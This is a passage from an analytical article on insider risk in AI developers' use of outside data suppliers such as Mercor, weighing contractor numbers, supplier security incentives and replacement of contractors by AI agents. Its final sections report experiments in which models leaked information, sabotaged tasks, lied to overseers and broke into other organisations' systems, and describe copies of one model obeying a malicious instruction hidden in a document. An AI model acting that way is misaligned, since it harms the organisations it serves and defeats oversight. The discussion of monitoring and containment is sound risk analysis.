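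If the risk is the same every month, keeping a new contractor away from sensitive material for the first month of a year removes a twelfth of the risk but also a twelfth of the sensitive work. Delay is more useful when employers are especially likely to discover a problem in the first month, as with several suspected North Korean workers whom employers identified within two weeks. Otherwise, a better reason to delay access is that the contractor does not need it yet.

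Bringing the work in-house could reduce the number of people involved. If the 2,000 contractors each worked ten hours a week, 500 full-time employees could replace them, and the expected loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.025, provided each employee still saw only a twentieth of the secrets. But a manager with 500 permanent staff will want to move them to whatever is most urgent. Once each has worked on four parts, the expected loss is back at 0.1, and the developer has paid for a recruitment department without reducing the risk.

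In-house staff therefore suit steady work that depends on a compact, valuable method, provided the developer limits what those staff can see. Outside specialists suit work that is rare, short and easy to separate from the rest of the project. Many projects fall between the two. For example, 50 outside lawyers might write and answer legal questions, while a few employees turn the answers into scoring rules that the lawyers never see.

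### Who pays when a supplier fails

The breach did not damage Mercor's business very much. Mercor lost Meta as a customer and faces lawsuits from workers, but it kept other large customers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, whereas 茄子's summary compares it with the same period a year earlier. In July, Dina described talks about a $20 billion valuation as early and liable to fail, but in November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at that valuation from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce.

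If a developer's methods leaked, Mercor could not reverse the developer's loss. Any compensation would depend on their contract, and neither Mercor nor its clients appear to have disclosed how their contracts divide such losses. The developer might also struggle to prove what a stolen method was worth, or that a competitor got it from Mercor rather than from a former employee.

A supplier may spend too little on security because it bears only part of the loss from a breach. Consider a control that costs $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious breach by two percentage points. If a breach would reduce the value of a client's secrets by $200 million but cost the supplier only $20 million in lost business, the control saves the client an average of $4 million a year and the supplier $400,000. The supplier has no financial reason to buy it, although the two companies together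 would be better off if it did.

The client can solve this by paying for the control, or by making it a condition of the contract. It could instead demand full compensation for any breach, but a supplier without the money or insurance could not pay $200 million.

AI developers are in a strong position to set conditions for Mercor now, because most of its revenue comes from companies that build models. Their influence may not last, since Mercor expects these companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries, according to 茄子. A developer that wants its data stored separately from other clients' would do better to ask now.

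The workers have much less bargaining power. They had to give Mercor identity documents to get the work, and they cannot reduce the risk by using several suppliers, because each would need its own copy. Some losses also fall on people who have no contract with anyone involved, as when the models in Irregular's tests broke into other organisations' systems.

### Replacing contractors with AI agents

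Developers and suppliers could reduce the number of people with access by giving some work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody. It has also bought Deeptune, which recreates business software so that AI agents can practise in it. Some researchers think practice in this kind of simulated software could replace human feedback for certain tasks, because a program can check whether the agent finished the job.

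In that case fewer people would read grading guides, but the engineers who built the environments would know both the tasks and the scoring. Even if twenty engineers saw everything, the expected loss would be 0.02 of the secrets' value, compared with 0.1 for the 2,000 contractors in the example.

AI agents also need access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum about AI in US government agencies and their contractors, argues that organisations should treat these agents as possible insiders. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and lied to the people overseeing them. The memorandum acknowledges that behaviour in these artificial tests does not show what models will do in ordinary use, but adds that occasional cases have occurred outside the laboratory.

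They call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This overlooks a difference that matters for the worked example. Two thousand contractors have different motives and make different mistakes, so it is roughly reasonable to treat their leaks as independent. But if the workers were two thousand copies of one model, they might all follow the same malicious instruction hidden in a document, which could expose all twenty parts in an afternoon even if each copy saw only one.

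Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if both fail. A developer can apply some of these measures more strictly to software than to people. It can record everything an agent does without monitoring anyone's home. It can also give each copy a single task and then erase its working memory, so that no copy builds up knowledge of the project as a lawyer would over a month.

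The developer would also have to run the agents on computers it controls. If a supplier sends the same tasks to a cheap outside service, the prompts may pass through companies like those that leaked Dragos's planted secrets, and the grading guide will have reached more outsiders than before.
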